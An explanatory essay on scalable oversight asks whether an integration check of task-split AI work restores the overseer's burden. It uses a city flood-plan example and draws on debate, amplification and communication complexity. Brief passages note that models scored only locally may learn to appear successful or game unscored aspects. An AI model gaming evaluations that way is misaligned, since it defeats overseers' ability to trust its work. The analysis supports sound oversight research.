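# Does a final check of the assembled work bring back the burden that splitting the task was meant to remove?

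## How splitting a task helps an overseer, and why a final check is added

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge by themselves. Many of its methods split a large piece of work into parts small enough for someone to check. A recurring worry is that some faults lie in how the parts fit together, so someone still has to check the whole, which may take as much work as the split was meant to save.

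The difficulty first came up in training, where a developer needs some way to score what a model does. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photograph has the right label. But in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described harder tasks, which they called "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of such a task to do it or to judge whether a machine has done it well. The developer could wait several years to see how the economy fared, but a model learns very slowly from feedback like that. The developer could also score something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but the model may then learn to appear successful without doing the task well.

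Size is only one reason why work can be hard to judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) also mention work that is too technical for the user, such as raw machine code, and work whose effects appear late, such as putting a new gene into an ecosystem. But size is already a practical problem. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an AI mediator that condenses 1,000 people's opinions into one group statement, which makes it hard for a reader to tell whether the system made some of them up. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent acting on its own may also work faster than anyone can review.

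In all these cases there is an overseer, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept the work. The usual solution is to split the task until each piece is small enough for the overseer to judge. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses the example of summarising a book. The task is split into summarising each chapter, then each page, then each paragraph, and whoever handles a paragraph does not need to understand the book. The research organisation Ought called the general idea factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with 100 assistants who each have 100 assistants of their own, which makes 10,000 helpers at the second level, all working on "small and mostly independent tasks".

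A branch is one part of a split task, answered without seeing the other parts. A local check covers one branch, or one step and its immediate inputs. If the pieces are independent, the overseer needs only local checks. But in Ought's definition the pieces are only "mostly" independent, so local checks may not be enough.

### Three proposals from 2018

The idea of supervising AI this way goes back to three papers that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published between May and November 2018.

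In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a human expert works on a hard question with the help of several copies of the model being trained. The expert divides the question into subquestions, has a copy of the model answer each one, and combines the results into an answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which makes its copies slightly more useful in the next round. At the start the model answers at random and the expert does all the work, but later the expert mostly coordinates. The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. One copy compares how useful the designs are, another compares their total cost, and another searches for risks. Each of these questions can be split again. The subanswers do not settle how much extra cost is justified to serve more people, so the human has to decide that, perhaps with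 help from further copies.

The researchers tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as it did under ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting, depending on the problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. That is a real saving, but the researchers already knew how to split these problems and join the answers. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can do either for a messy real task.

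Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, splits up the evaluation of the work. A reward model learns from a user's feedback how to score an agent, and the agent then trains against those scores. Once one agent has learned a simple task this way, it helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and the process repeats on still harder tasks. Suppose the harder task is writing a fantasy novel. The user cannot read a whole novel for every score, so agents trained earlier summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The user has to choose which aspects to assess and then combine the agents' reports into one verdict. Leike and colleagues warn that the list of aspects "needs to be exhaustive", because the new agent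 may do anything with an aspect that nobody scores.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. All the arguments that bear on a question would form an enormous tree, but the judge follows only one path down it, because each debater attacks the weakest point it can find in the other's case. If the answer is a 100-page document, the debaters show the judge small extracts, and the judge does not read the rest. The judge therefore settles one narrow dispute and relies on the opposing debater to have raised any serious fault elsewhere in the document, though this reliance has its own weaknesses.

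The three proposals are closely related. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Leike and colleagues describe their own scheme as an instance of amplification. All three remain the standard examples. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, names them when discussing how to supervise AI systems that do safety research. It criticises existing methods for assuming that recombination, the step that turns the branch answers into one answer, is straightforward. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which tasks split usefully is also still an open question.

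Developers have also built splitting and recombination into ordinary products. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes an agent system that splits a long request into an ordered list of subtasks, completes them, and passes the answers to a "synthesizer" that assembles the final result. Its later subtasks receive a record of the earlier ones, so they are not branches in the strict sense. For some jobs, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends separating the work more strictly by giving each subagent its own clean context, because a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant material accumulates there.

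### A city emergency plan in 100 parts

Suppose a city with 100 districts asks an AI system for a flood emergency plan. The system gives each district to a separate branch, which writes a 1,000-word plan without seeing the other 99 plans. The assembled plan is 100,000 words long. The overseer, who is the official who has to sign it, has time to read 5,000 words carefully, or five of the 100 district plans.

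Local checks are easy at this size because each one means reading 1,000 words, well within the overseer's limit. Any competent colleague can therefore do one, and the overseer need not do all hundred. The 2018 proposals reduce the overseer's work further by giving most of the routine judging to a model that predicts what the human would decide. Suppose that, under either arrangement, every district plan passes. The shelters exist, the prices are right, the roads lead where the plan says, and a resident could follow the instructions.

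The city also has some global constraints, which are requirements on several branches together. There are four.

The total cost must stay under a budget of $50 million. Each branch has priced its boats, sandbags and overtime correctly, and none of the plans looks extravagant. But the hundred plans average $560,000 each, so together they cost $56 million. Even a week spent studying the plan for District 23 would not reveal the extra $6 million, because the overspend appears only when the costs of all the plans are added up.

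The city wants the evacuation threshold to be the same in every district. The branch for District 40 uses a threshold of 4 metres at the main river gauge, while the branch for District 41, across the street, uses 4.5 metres. An engineer could defend either figure. But when the river is at 4.2 metres, police evacuate District 40 while schools across the street stay open.

Another rule is that no ambulance may serve two districts at once. Districts 17 and 62 both list Ambulance 9 for the first two hours of a flood. Both entries pass because the ambulance exists, has a crew, and is close enough to reach either district. *Disaster Preparedness* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a very similar problem, drawing on interviews with people who ran hospitals and nursing homes in areas hit by Hurricanes Charley and Katrina. Administrators had contracts with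 transport companies, and a reader who inspected one nursing home's arrangements would have found a valid contract. But in several communities the same companies had contracts with other facilities nearby. GAO found that this may be enough for a small evacuation but did not work when many facilities had to leave together.

Last, the plan must treat the city's people fairly, and judging that requires looking at the whole plan. Suppose the plan for District 75 has residents without cars wait six hours for a bus. That may be the shortest wait in the city, or it may be three times the wait in the richer districts up the hill, and someone who reads only the District 75 plan can't tell which. Even with all hundred waiting times listed together, someone would have to decide how much of the difference the distances and roads justify, and how much comes from giving the poorer districts less.

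Every district plan has passed its local check, but the city plan breaks the first three constraints and may break the fourth. Each breach is an integration fault, which is a fault in the combined work that no one can see by reading any branch alone.

Integration faults can occur even when the branches agree. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). If the ten findings are treated as independent, the risk looks low. But if they all rest on the same unproven theory of how such models behave, the risk is much higher than it looks, because an error in the theory would undermine all ten. Each paper can report its own results and uncertainty accurately, and the combined assessment can still be wrong if nobody accounts for the shared theory. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level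 failure.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

Anyone who puts the right two plans side by side can see the conflicts over the river gauge and the ambulance. Other conflicts are harder to see. Suppose the plan for District 8 allows 40 minutes to empty the district. That figure is right only if every lane of the north bridge carries traffic out of the city, but the branch doesn't state this condition. The plan for District 9 sends rescue vehicles into the city over the same bridge. The branch for District 8 has made an implicit choice, which is an unstated decision that other branches also depend on.

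Programmers who run several AI agents in parallel have often met this problem. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a blog post from a company that makes coding agents, describes two agents that share the job of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One draws the bird and the other draws the background, in completely different visual styles, because neither can see the other's work. In a follow-up ten months later, *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) recalled that parallel agents made choices about style, edge cases and code patterns that often conflicted, which made the products fragile. Yan added that a lot had changed since. A more capable branch no doubt guesses better at what the others are doing, but it is still guessing as long as it cannot see their work. The isolation that keeps each branch small and easy to check also keeps it from noticing these conflicts.

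### The check at the end

An integration check is therefore made after the branches are combined, to see whether they fit together and meet the original request. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the amplification paper, includes an early relative of this check. It splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. Making the interaction a separate question works when the person splitting the task can foresee the danger. A city official would surely think to ask about the budget and might well ask about ambulances, but would be unlikely to ask about the lanes of the north bridge before reading the plans for Districts 8 and 9. A check on the combined plan can, in principle, catch problems that nobody thought of when dividing the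 work.

Human planners have the same aim. *Operational Planning*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the goal of the official planning guidance as "integrated, coordinated, and synchronized plans".

What Leike and colleagues say about aspects that nobody scores implies a further reason for a final check with AI systems. If the only scores in training come from local checks, a branch scores higher by promising its district more boats, more overtime and first claim on every ambulance, and its score doesn't fall when the city runs out of money. We should therefore expect more overspending the longer training goes on, even though each branch aims only to write a good plan for its district.

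An integration check, like any check, places a verification burden on the overseer, which consists of the amount of material to read and the difficulty of the judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that oversight methods shift this burden in different ways. In debate, for instance, a person judges between competing explanations, while in recursive reward modelling learned evaluators do some of the judging. A check can also require a lot of reading but little judgement. Adding up a hundred costs is simple, but the overseer has to find the figures in a hundred different plans. Checking fairness is hard in both ways, because the facts are scattered across the whole city plan and reasonable people will still disagree about what they show once someone has gathered them.

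## The objection, premise by premise

Set out step by step, the worry about the city plan is an argument with five premises.

1. Local checks certify only the branches.
2. Some faults lie only in the combination of the branches.
3. Only a check that covers the combination can find those faults.
4. Such a check must inspect about as much material as the whole work contains.
5. The overseer cannot inspect that much, which is why somebody split the task in the first place.

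If all five premises hold, the overseer must either skip the integration check and sign a plan that may be $6 million over budget, or do the check and face the full task again.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since a local check looks at one branch. If anything, it overstates what local checks can do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The researchers could flag some invalid arguments this way, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

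Premise 2 needs only one example, and the double-booked ambulance provides it. Developers meet such faults in practice too. *OneDayAgent* adds a check after the final assembly because long jobs can lose early requirements and produce work that is "locally plausible but globally incomplete".

The word "covers" in premise 3 is ambiguous. A check could cover the combination by taking something from every branch, such as one cost figure from each district plan, or by reading every branch in full. The existence of integration faults implies only that a check must cover the combination in the first, weaker sense. Someone with all hundred cost figures can spot an overspend without reading the rest of each plan, such as the details about sandbags.

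Premise 5 is true of the city official by assumption, since the official has time to read only 5,000 words of a 100,000-word plan. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this gap to widen. The supply of AI labour grows with computing power, while oversight remains a human process that cannot grow in the same way.

So the objection depends on premise 4, the claim about size. If the integration check needed only 3,000 well-chosen words, the other four premises could all be true and the official would still have time to spare. For the budget, premise 4 is plainly false, because a hundred district names and their costs come to a few hundred words, though someone has to copy out the right figures. The premise is much more plausible for implicit choices, because until someone notices that two districts are relying on the same lanes of the north bridge, nobody can tell which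 sentences are safe to leave out.

### Why the check may have to be so large

Premise 4 gets some firmer support from communication complexity, the mathematical study of how much information people must exchange to answer a question about data divided among them. In its best-known problem, set disjointness, two people each hold a list drawn from the same *n* possible items and want to know whether any item is on both lists. The officials of Districts 17 and 62 face this problem when they compare their vehicles. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves that any fixed procedure that never makes a mistake needs at least *n* bits of communication in the worst case. That is about as many as one official would use to send the entire list, as a yes or no for each of the *n* vehicles.

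To prove this, let the first list be any set *S*, and let the second contain every item that is not in *S*. These lists never overlap, and there are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to choose them. Suppose that two different choices, *S* with its complement and *T* with its complement, led to exactly the same exchange of messages. Each person's messages depend only on that person's list and the messages so far, so the same exchange would also occur if one person held *S* and the other held the complement of *T*, or if one held *T* and the other held the complement of *S*. The answer would be "no overlap" in both cases. But *S* and *T* differ, so at least one of these mixed pairs shares an item, and for that pair the answer would be wrong. Each of the 2<sup>n</sup> choices must therefore produce a different exchange, and it takes at least *n* bits to tell 2<sup>n</sup> exchanges apart.

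Woodruff and Zhang (2013), in *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive*, studied the same difficulty with many machines, each holding part of a data set. Their problems include counting the distinct items across all the machines and determining whether a network is connected when each machine knows only some of its links. For many such questions, an exact answer requires about as much communication as sending all the data to one centre. An approximate answer can need far less. With 1,000 machines and a billion possible items, counting the distinct items to within 1 per cent takes roughly 66 million bits. An exact count takes roughly a billion or more, even if only one in a hundred of the possible items turns up. Woodruff and Zhang also suggest reducing communication by arranging the data well beforehand or exploiting a known pattern in it.

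These theorems only partly support premise 4, because they describe the worst case and apply only to the data that bear on the question. If only 20 words in each district plan concern vehicles, the theorem on disjointness applies to those 2,000 words, not to the other 98,000. Premise 4 holds in full only where any sentence in one plan might matter to any other plan.

### Finding a conflict and ruling one out

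Only one of the two possible answers to the disjointness problem also needs a long proof. Suppose a helper has seen both vehicle lists and wants to convince the two officials that the lists overlap. The helper only has to name a shared vehicle, and each official can look it up. If there are 1,024 possible vehicles, the name takes 10 bits. But if the lists don't overlap, the helper may need a message of at least 1,024 bits to prove it. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) gives the general rule that the length of a proof of overlap grows with the logarithm of the number of items, while the length of a proof of no overlap grows in proportion to that number.

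*The communication complexity of the inevitable intersection problem* (2016) attributes the difference to the fact that a successful search produces a short witness, a small piece of evidence that is enough to show a fault. An example is "Ambulance 9 is in the plans for both District 17 and District 62", which the overseer can confirm by reading two lines.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser asks about one speaker, Lee, who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. That one comparison is enough to reject the schedule. If Lee's sessions had not overlapped, the organiser would have learned only that Lee could attend both. When a schedule has to meet *J* requirements and breaks just one of them, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in *J* chance of finding the fault.

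Premise 4 is therefore about certifying that there is no fault. Finding a fault can take little effort, at least for an overseer whose helper points to it. But the official has to decide whether to sign, and an empty list of conflicts may mean that the plan is sound or that nobody looked in the right place.

### What it means for the burden to return

People who say that the final check brings the burden back may mean that the overseer has as much to read as before, as premise 4 claims. They may also mean that the judgement is as hard as before, which can be true even of a one-page table of the districts' waiting times. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting remains useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the main task, although they expect human experts to go on disagreeing about some subtasks. The same test should apply to the integration check. If the city plan was hard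 to judge because of fairness, the table gives the overseer much less to read but makes the judgement very little easier.

Reading and difficulty also affect each other, because people make more mistakes when they have more to keep in mind. Zhang and colleagues model this with a formula for how reliably a person carries out a check:

*c* = *f* × e<sup>−ℓ/r</sup>

Here *c* is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly, *f* rises with effort and expertise, ℓ is the amount the person must read and keep in mind, and *r* rises with expertise. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a reviewer has to check the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). In the model, a reviewer who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right only 93.8 per cent of the time, so the probability of accepting a wrong product is up to 6.2 per cent. If the reviewer spends the same effort on five smaller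 randomised tests, this upper limit falls to 3.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues assumed the loads rather than measuring them. When they halve the assumed load of the full multiplication, its upper limit falls to 3.4 per cent and the advantage of splitting almost disappears.

The example also favors splitting more than the city plan would. Each small test multiplies the matrices by a random list of numbers and compares the results, so an error anywhere in the product has at least an even chance of showing up in each test. Each test is therefore easy and still covers the whole product, whereas a local check of one district plan covers only that district.

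Finally, the burden may return to someone or something other than the overseer. In *OneDayAgent*, a model compares the final product with the original request, the answers to all the subtasks and any attached files. The check is as large as premise 4 predicts, since it covers more than the final product alone, but no person has to do the reading. The overseer instead has to decide whether to trust the model.

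### Splitting the final check as well

An obvious reply is that if the integration check is too large, it can be split just as the original task was. One helper compares District 1 with District 2, another compares District 1 with District 3, and so on. Each comparison requires reading 2,000 words, which is well within anyone's limit.

The number of comparisons is the problem. A hundred branches make 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. Each branch appears in 99 pairs, so reading every pair in full means reading the whole plan 99 times. Checking larger groups of branches would take far more reading.

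| Plans read together | Number of groups | Words to read | Multiple of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 9.9 million | 99 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 485.1 million | 4,851 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | about 376 billion | about 3.8 million |

Helpers can save some reading by working in batches. Someone who reads five plans at a sitting can compare ten pairs, so comparing all 4,950 pairs takes at least 495 sittings. That is still about 2.5 million words of reading, or 25 times the length of the whole plan.

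Comparing pairs would catch the ambulance, the river gauge and perhaps the north bridge, but it would miss other faults. Suppose Districts 5, 6 and 7 each send 300 people to the same school, which has beds for 700. The school can take the people from any two of these districts, but not from all three. No group in the table is large enough to reveal the overspend, because at the average cost it takes 90 district plans to pass $50 million.

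Yet the budget is the easiest of the four global constraints to split. Twenty helpers can each read five plans and report a subtotal, and the overseer then adds up the twenty numbers, so each plan is read only once. This works because everyone knows in advance what to look for and how to combine the answers. For some other constraints, the structure of the problem means that a modest set of pairwise checks is enough. The enormous numbers in the table come from looking for conflicts that nobody has foreseen.

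If the helpers are machines, having them read 9.9 million words may be feasible, and the overseer reads only what they report. But their mistakes can bring back some of the burden. If they wrongly report a conflict in one pair out of every hundred, they will raise about 50 false alarms, and an overseer who settles each one by reading both plans will read about 100,000 words, as much as the whole city plan. Quoting the two clashing sentences in each report would help a lot, but sentences can look contradictory out of context. Real conflicts also create more work. After the branch for District 40 changes its evacuation threshold, somebody has to compare the new version with the other 99 plans, which means reading another 198,000 words.

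### Wentworth and Wei Dai on whether problems split

The arithmetic assumes that the task splits sensibly. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that most real intellectual problems don't. His evidence came largely from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two working together. He pointed out that people have had centuries to solve this problem and could have made plenty of money by doing so, yet they still have no good general solution.

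He also cited an experiment by Ought. Participants worked on a programming puzzle one after another, for a few minutes each, and left notes in a shared document. By one participant's account, people spent most of their time catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. The short turns weaken this evidence. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted trouble because of them, and said that half an hour each would have made him much more optimistic. The participants also worked in sequence, so the experiment didn't test whether separate branches fit together.

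Wentworth accepted that some problems split very well, as assembly lines show. But supervising AI by splitting tasks means splitting one problem after another, including the subproblems, and he argued that a single subproblem that people cannot split can defeat the whole scheme. The risk does grow quickly with the number of subproblems. If each of 100 subproblems has an independent 99 per cent chance of splitting well, all of them split well only about 37 per cent of the time. Still, a subproblem that does not split well defeats the scheme only if it is too large for the overseer to handle whole, or if nobody notices that the split has gone wrong. The official, for example, can read a 4,000-word subproblem without splitting it.

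Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, replied that human institutions are a misleading guide because their members have different interests and values, even when most of them are trying to help. Their labour is also expensive, so institutions have to limit how much of it they use, including for coordination. Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of why firms and markets are inefficient nearly always depend on conflicting interests, and that most of the inefficiency disappears from their models without that assumption. Copies of one AI model might have no such conflicts, and their labour would be cheap.

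Wentworth answered that these schemes mostly use imitations of people, which would bring human habits with them. A persuasive message could travel up a tree of well-meaning helpers whether or not it was true, because each helper would pass on what seemed most convincing. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but still spent hours every week negotiating rules. They did much better once each person paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Even honest residents had found it hard to work out how badly each activity could affect everyone else.

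Wentworth was less sure about the cost of labour. If extra coordinators solved the problem, he would have expected organisations to spend more on them than on anything else, and most don't. But he allowed that good coordinators are very expensive and that managers may hire too few of them in order to protect their own influence. He also accepted Shah's point that people can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to each new employee. Dai, who was sceptical of these schemes for other reasons, still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

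After this exchange, Dai's point about interests is weaker than the point about labour. The branches for Districts 40 and 41 had no rival aims, but they still chose different thresholds because neither could see the other's plan. Free labour, however, would make millions of words of comparison feasible.

Experiments with AI agents bear on both points. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 computer programs, using only the documentation and a copy of each program that they could run but not read. A lead agent in each team divided the task and put the results together. When every member was the same strong model, teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

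Samway and colleagues also assigned between 2 and 16 cheaper workers to a strong lead. When the workers explored the program and helped to plan, results kept improving up to 16 workers. When they wrote the code, results stopped improving after four. The workers rarely wrote to the same file, so direct conflicts don't explain the plateau. The extra workers mostly split the code into more files for the lead to integrate, and added no new information about the program. Samway and colleagues ran each team size only once, but the pattern suggests that cheaper workers are better at gathering information than at producing parts that somebody else must fit together. These leads had an easier job than the city official, because they could still keep the whole program in view.

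On a second, much smaller benchmark of 16 tasks, dividing up the code-writing helped most. There the agents started with the file layout and an outline of every function, so someone had already decided how the parts would fit together.

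## When checks on the parts guarantee the whole

Comparing every pair of district plans means reading 9.9 million words, and can still miss a fault that involves three districts at once. But sometimes a far smaller set of comparisons guarantees that the whole plan fits together. Mathematicians know a lot about when that happens, as long as someone can write down the requirements.

Suppose Districts 1, 2 and 3 all border one another, and their rescue crews share two radio channels. Neighbouring districts must use different channels, or their crews will drown each other out. Under each district's plan, crews take whichever channel the neighbours are not using. Any two districts can do this by taking one channel each, but all three can't, because the last to choose will find both channels in use.

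This fault is hard to find because the plans leave the choice open. If all three had named a channel, two would have named the same one, and comparing those two plans would have exposed the clash. Once the plans settle every choice, a checker only has to test each requirement once. But emergency plans often leave choices open because nobody knows in advance which roads will flood. An implicit choice can have the same effect without anyone noticing. The plans for Districts 8 and 9 each work for some use of the north bridge, but neither mentions that the two districts have to agree on that use.

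### Trees of constraints

Computer scientists describe such problems as constraint networks, which consist of variables, a set of options for each variable, and constraints that list the acceptable combinations of options. In the radio example, the variables are the three districts' channels, the options are A and B, and each constraint requires two neighbours to differ. A solution picks one option for every variable and satisfies every constraint. If we draw a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a constraint, we can see the network's shape, which is a triangle in the radio example.

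Freuder (1982), in *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search*, studied when a search can build a solution one variable at a time without going back to change an earlier choice. If the network is a tree, meaning that its lines form no closed loop, checks between neighbours are enough. A helper chooses one district as the root and works inwards towards it from the outer ends of the tree. At each line, the helper crosses off any option of the inner district that is incompatible with every option the outer district has left. If any district loses all its options, there is no solution. Otherwise the helper picks any remaining option for the root and works outwards, giving each district an option compatible with the one chosen for the neighbour just inside it. The first pass guarantees that such an option exists, and it cannot conflict with any other earlier choice because the district's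 other neighbours have not been assigned yet.

In the triangle, the same check rules out no channels, because a district can use either channel as long as its neighbour uses the other. The assignment fails at the last district, because its two neighbours already use both channels.

A tree connecting 100 districts has only 99 lines. Checking every line means reading 198,000 words, about twice the length of the whole plan rather than 99 times. Each comparison still involves only the two districts' plans, 2,000 words in total, and a short note about which options remain. So if the city's constraints formed a tree, premise 4 would be true of the total reading, but helpers could divide that reading into small pieces without missing anything.

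### Tables that agree two at a time

Some constraints involve more than two districts, so lines between pairs of dots don't fully describe them. An exact result from database theory covers these constraints too. Suppose each office in the city keeps a table with a column for each district it deals with and a row for each arrangement it would accept. Two tables are consistent if deleting all but their shared columns leaves the same rows in both. A whole collection is globally consistent if someone could build one table, covering every district, from which each office could recover its own table by deleting the other columns.

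In *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, Beeri, Fagin and colleagues (1983) proved that consistency between every two tables guarantees global consistency exactly when the tables overlap in a pattern they called acyclic. Atserias and Kolaitis (2021) give an equivalent test in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*. The pattern is acyclic if the tables can be arranged in a tree so that, for each district, the tables that include it form one connected piece.

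A chain of tables for Districts 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4 passes this test, but the radio triangle fails it. The triangle's tables cover Districts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1, and each has the rows AB and BA. Any two of these tables are consistent, because both channels appear in the column they share. But no assignment of channels to the three districts satisfies all three tables.

If a pattern has a cycle, some collection of tables with that pattern will pass every pairwise comparison and still not fit together. Other collections with the same pattern may fit together, as the triangle would if the crews had a third channel. Larger tables don't remove the problem. Atserias and Kolaitis describe a cyclic pattern in which every table leaves out just one column. So a hundred helpers could each study a different set of 99 of the 100 districts, find that any two of their tables are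 consistent, and still have no arrangement that works for the whole city.

Honeyman, Ladner and Yannakakis proved in 1980 that deciding whether tables are globally consistent is NP-complete in general, even if every table has only two columns. NP-complete problems are the hardest in a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the family, but whether such a method exists is still an open question, known as P versus NP. The proof uses a problem very like the radio example. With three channels, each pair of neighbours has a table of the six ways to differ. These tables fit together exactly when three colours are enough to colour the network so that neighbours always differ.

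Counting people can make the problem harder. Suppose one table gives the number of residents for each district and shelter, another for each shelter and bus route, and a third for each bus route and district. Atserias and Kolaitis show that deciding whether any assignment of residents matches all three tables is NP-complete, both for this triangle and for every other cyclic pattern. If the tables list only acceptable combinations, without numbers of people, the time needed grows manageably for any fixed pattern.

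However hard it is to find a way of settling the open choices, checking one is easy. If the city lies in ten rows of ten districts, 180 pairs of districts share a side. A helper who has found a working set of channels can hand over a hundred letters, one for each district, and the overseer can test them with 180 quick comparisons. It therefore makes sense to settle as many choices as possible during recombination, though the crews lose some flexibility on the night. If the helper finds no working set, the overseer learns much less, because there may be none or the helper may have given up too early.

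### Networks that are almost trees

A city map is full of loops, but some loops add little to the work of checking. Suppose 99 districts form a ring around a lake, and neighbouring districts must use different radio channels, A or B. Because 99 is odd, no assignment works. Any 98 of the districts can alternate between A and B without a clash, so someone who studies only 98 of the plans will find nothing wrong. A chain of helpers can still find the fault by passing on a few letters. If District 1 takes A, District 2 must take B, District 3 must take A, and so on round to District 99, which must take A and clashes with District 1. Starting with B fails in the same way. Each helper only has to look at two neighbouring districts and remember what District 1 chose.

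Treewidth measures how close a network is to a tree. *Limits of Preprocessing* (2011) gives the standard definition, in which one sorts the variables into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. Every variable must appear in at least one group, and any two variables that share a constraint must appear together in at least one group. The groups that contain any given variable must form one connected piece of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. A tree has treewidth 1. The ring has treewidth 2, because groups of three are enough if each contains District 1 and two districts that are next to each other.

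A helper can treat each group as a single large variable and try every combination of its options. With *n* variables, *d* options for each and treewidth *k*, a group has at most *k* + 1 variables and so at most *d*<sup>*k*+1</sup> combinations. About *n* groups cover the network, which gives a total cost of roughly

*n* × *d*<sup>*k*+1</sup> steps.

Freuder's *Complexity of K-Tree Structured Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1990) establishes a bound of this kind, in which the work grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with *k*. *New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves a similar bound for a broader class of problems, assuming someone supplies the groups.

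Suppose each of the 100 districts has ten possible evacuation schedules, and the schedules of neighbouring districts have to fit together. If the districts lie in two rows along the river, the treewidth is 2 and the formula gives 100 × 10<sup>3</sup>, or 100,000 steps. If they lie in ten rows of ten, the treewidth is 10 and the formula gives 100 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>13</sup> steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take a ten-thousandth of a second for the two-row layout, just under three hours for the ten-row layout, and about three million years for a layout with treewidth 20.

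Human helpers would struggle much earlier, because each group has to give the next a list of the combinations still possible for the districts they share. That list can have 100 entries with groups of three, and 10,000 with groups of five, the most plans the official can read.

Finding good groups can also be hard. According to *Solving Infinite-Domain CSPs Using the Patchwork Property* (2021), determining whether a network has treewidth at most *k* is NP-complete. For any fixed *k*, though, a computer can do this and build the groups in time proportional to the size of the network.

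The formula gives the number of steps one method takes, so a high treewidth doesn't prove that the check must be slow. For the budget, the formula far overstates the work needed. A single constraint covers all 100 districts, so the network has a line between every two of them. As *Tractable Optimization Problems through Hypergraph-Based Structural Restrictions* (2012) points out, such a network has treewidth *n* − 1, which is 99 for the city. If each district had ten possible costs, the formula would give 10<sup>102</sup> steps. A clerk could instead take the cheapest option in each district and add up a hundred numbers. The formula is so high because it allows for any rule about the hundred costs, and a limit on their sum is a very simple rule.

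Low treewidth does not protect against leaving out a constraint. If the network has no line for the north bridge, Districts 8 and 9 can pass every check in it and still send traffic into each other.

### How much two branches must tell each other

Treewidth is mainly useful when plans leave choices open. Once those choices are settled, the remaining problem is to bring the relevant facts together, and communication complexity measures how much information must be exchanged to do that.

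Computing a sum takes very little communication. The official for District 1 sends a cost to the official for District 2, who adds another and passes on the total, and so on. Any whole number of dollars up to 50 million fits in 26 bits, so a hundred such messages take 2,600 bits, however long the plans are. If the total exceeds the limit, the officials can stop.

Suppose every branch is meant to use the same million-bit record of road closures, and two officials want to check that their copies match. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* describes a random test that requires them to exchange only a few bits, even though a single difference could be anywhere. A fixed procedure that never makes a mistake needs about a million bits in the worst case.

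Both officials check the same random selection of positions in their copies of the record, and each position has a 50% chance of being included. Each official counts the 1s at those positions and reports only whether the count is odd or even. If the copies are identical, the reports always match. If the copies differ at some position, including that position changes one official's report but not the other's, so the reports disagree exactly half the time, whatever the rest of the selection contains. After 20 random selections, the chance of missing a difference is about one in a million.

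This takes 20 bits if the officials already share a source of random numbers. If they have to send each other their random choices, it takes about log *n* bits (*Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds*, 2019), which is still tiny compared with the record. The officials should make the random choices only after both copies are final. Otherwise, someone who knew the choices could prepare a false copy that passes.

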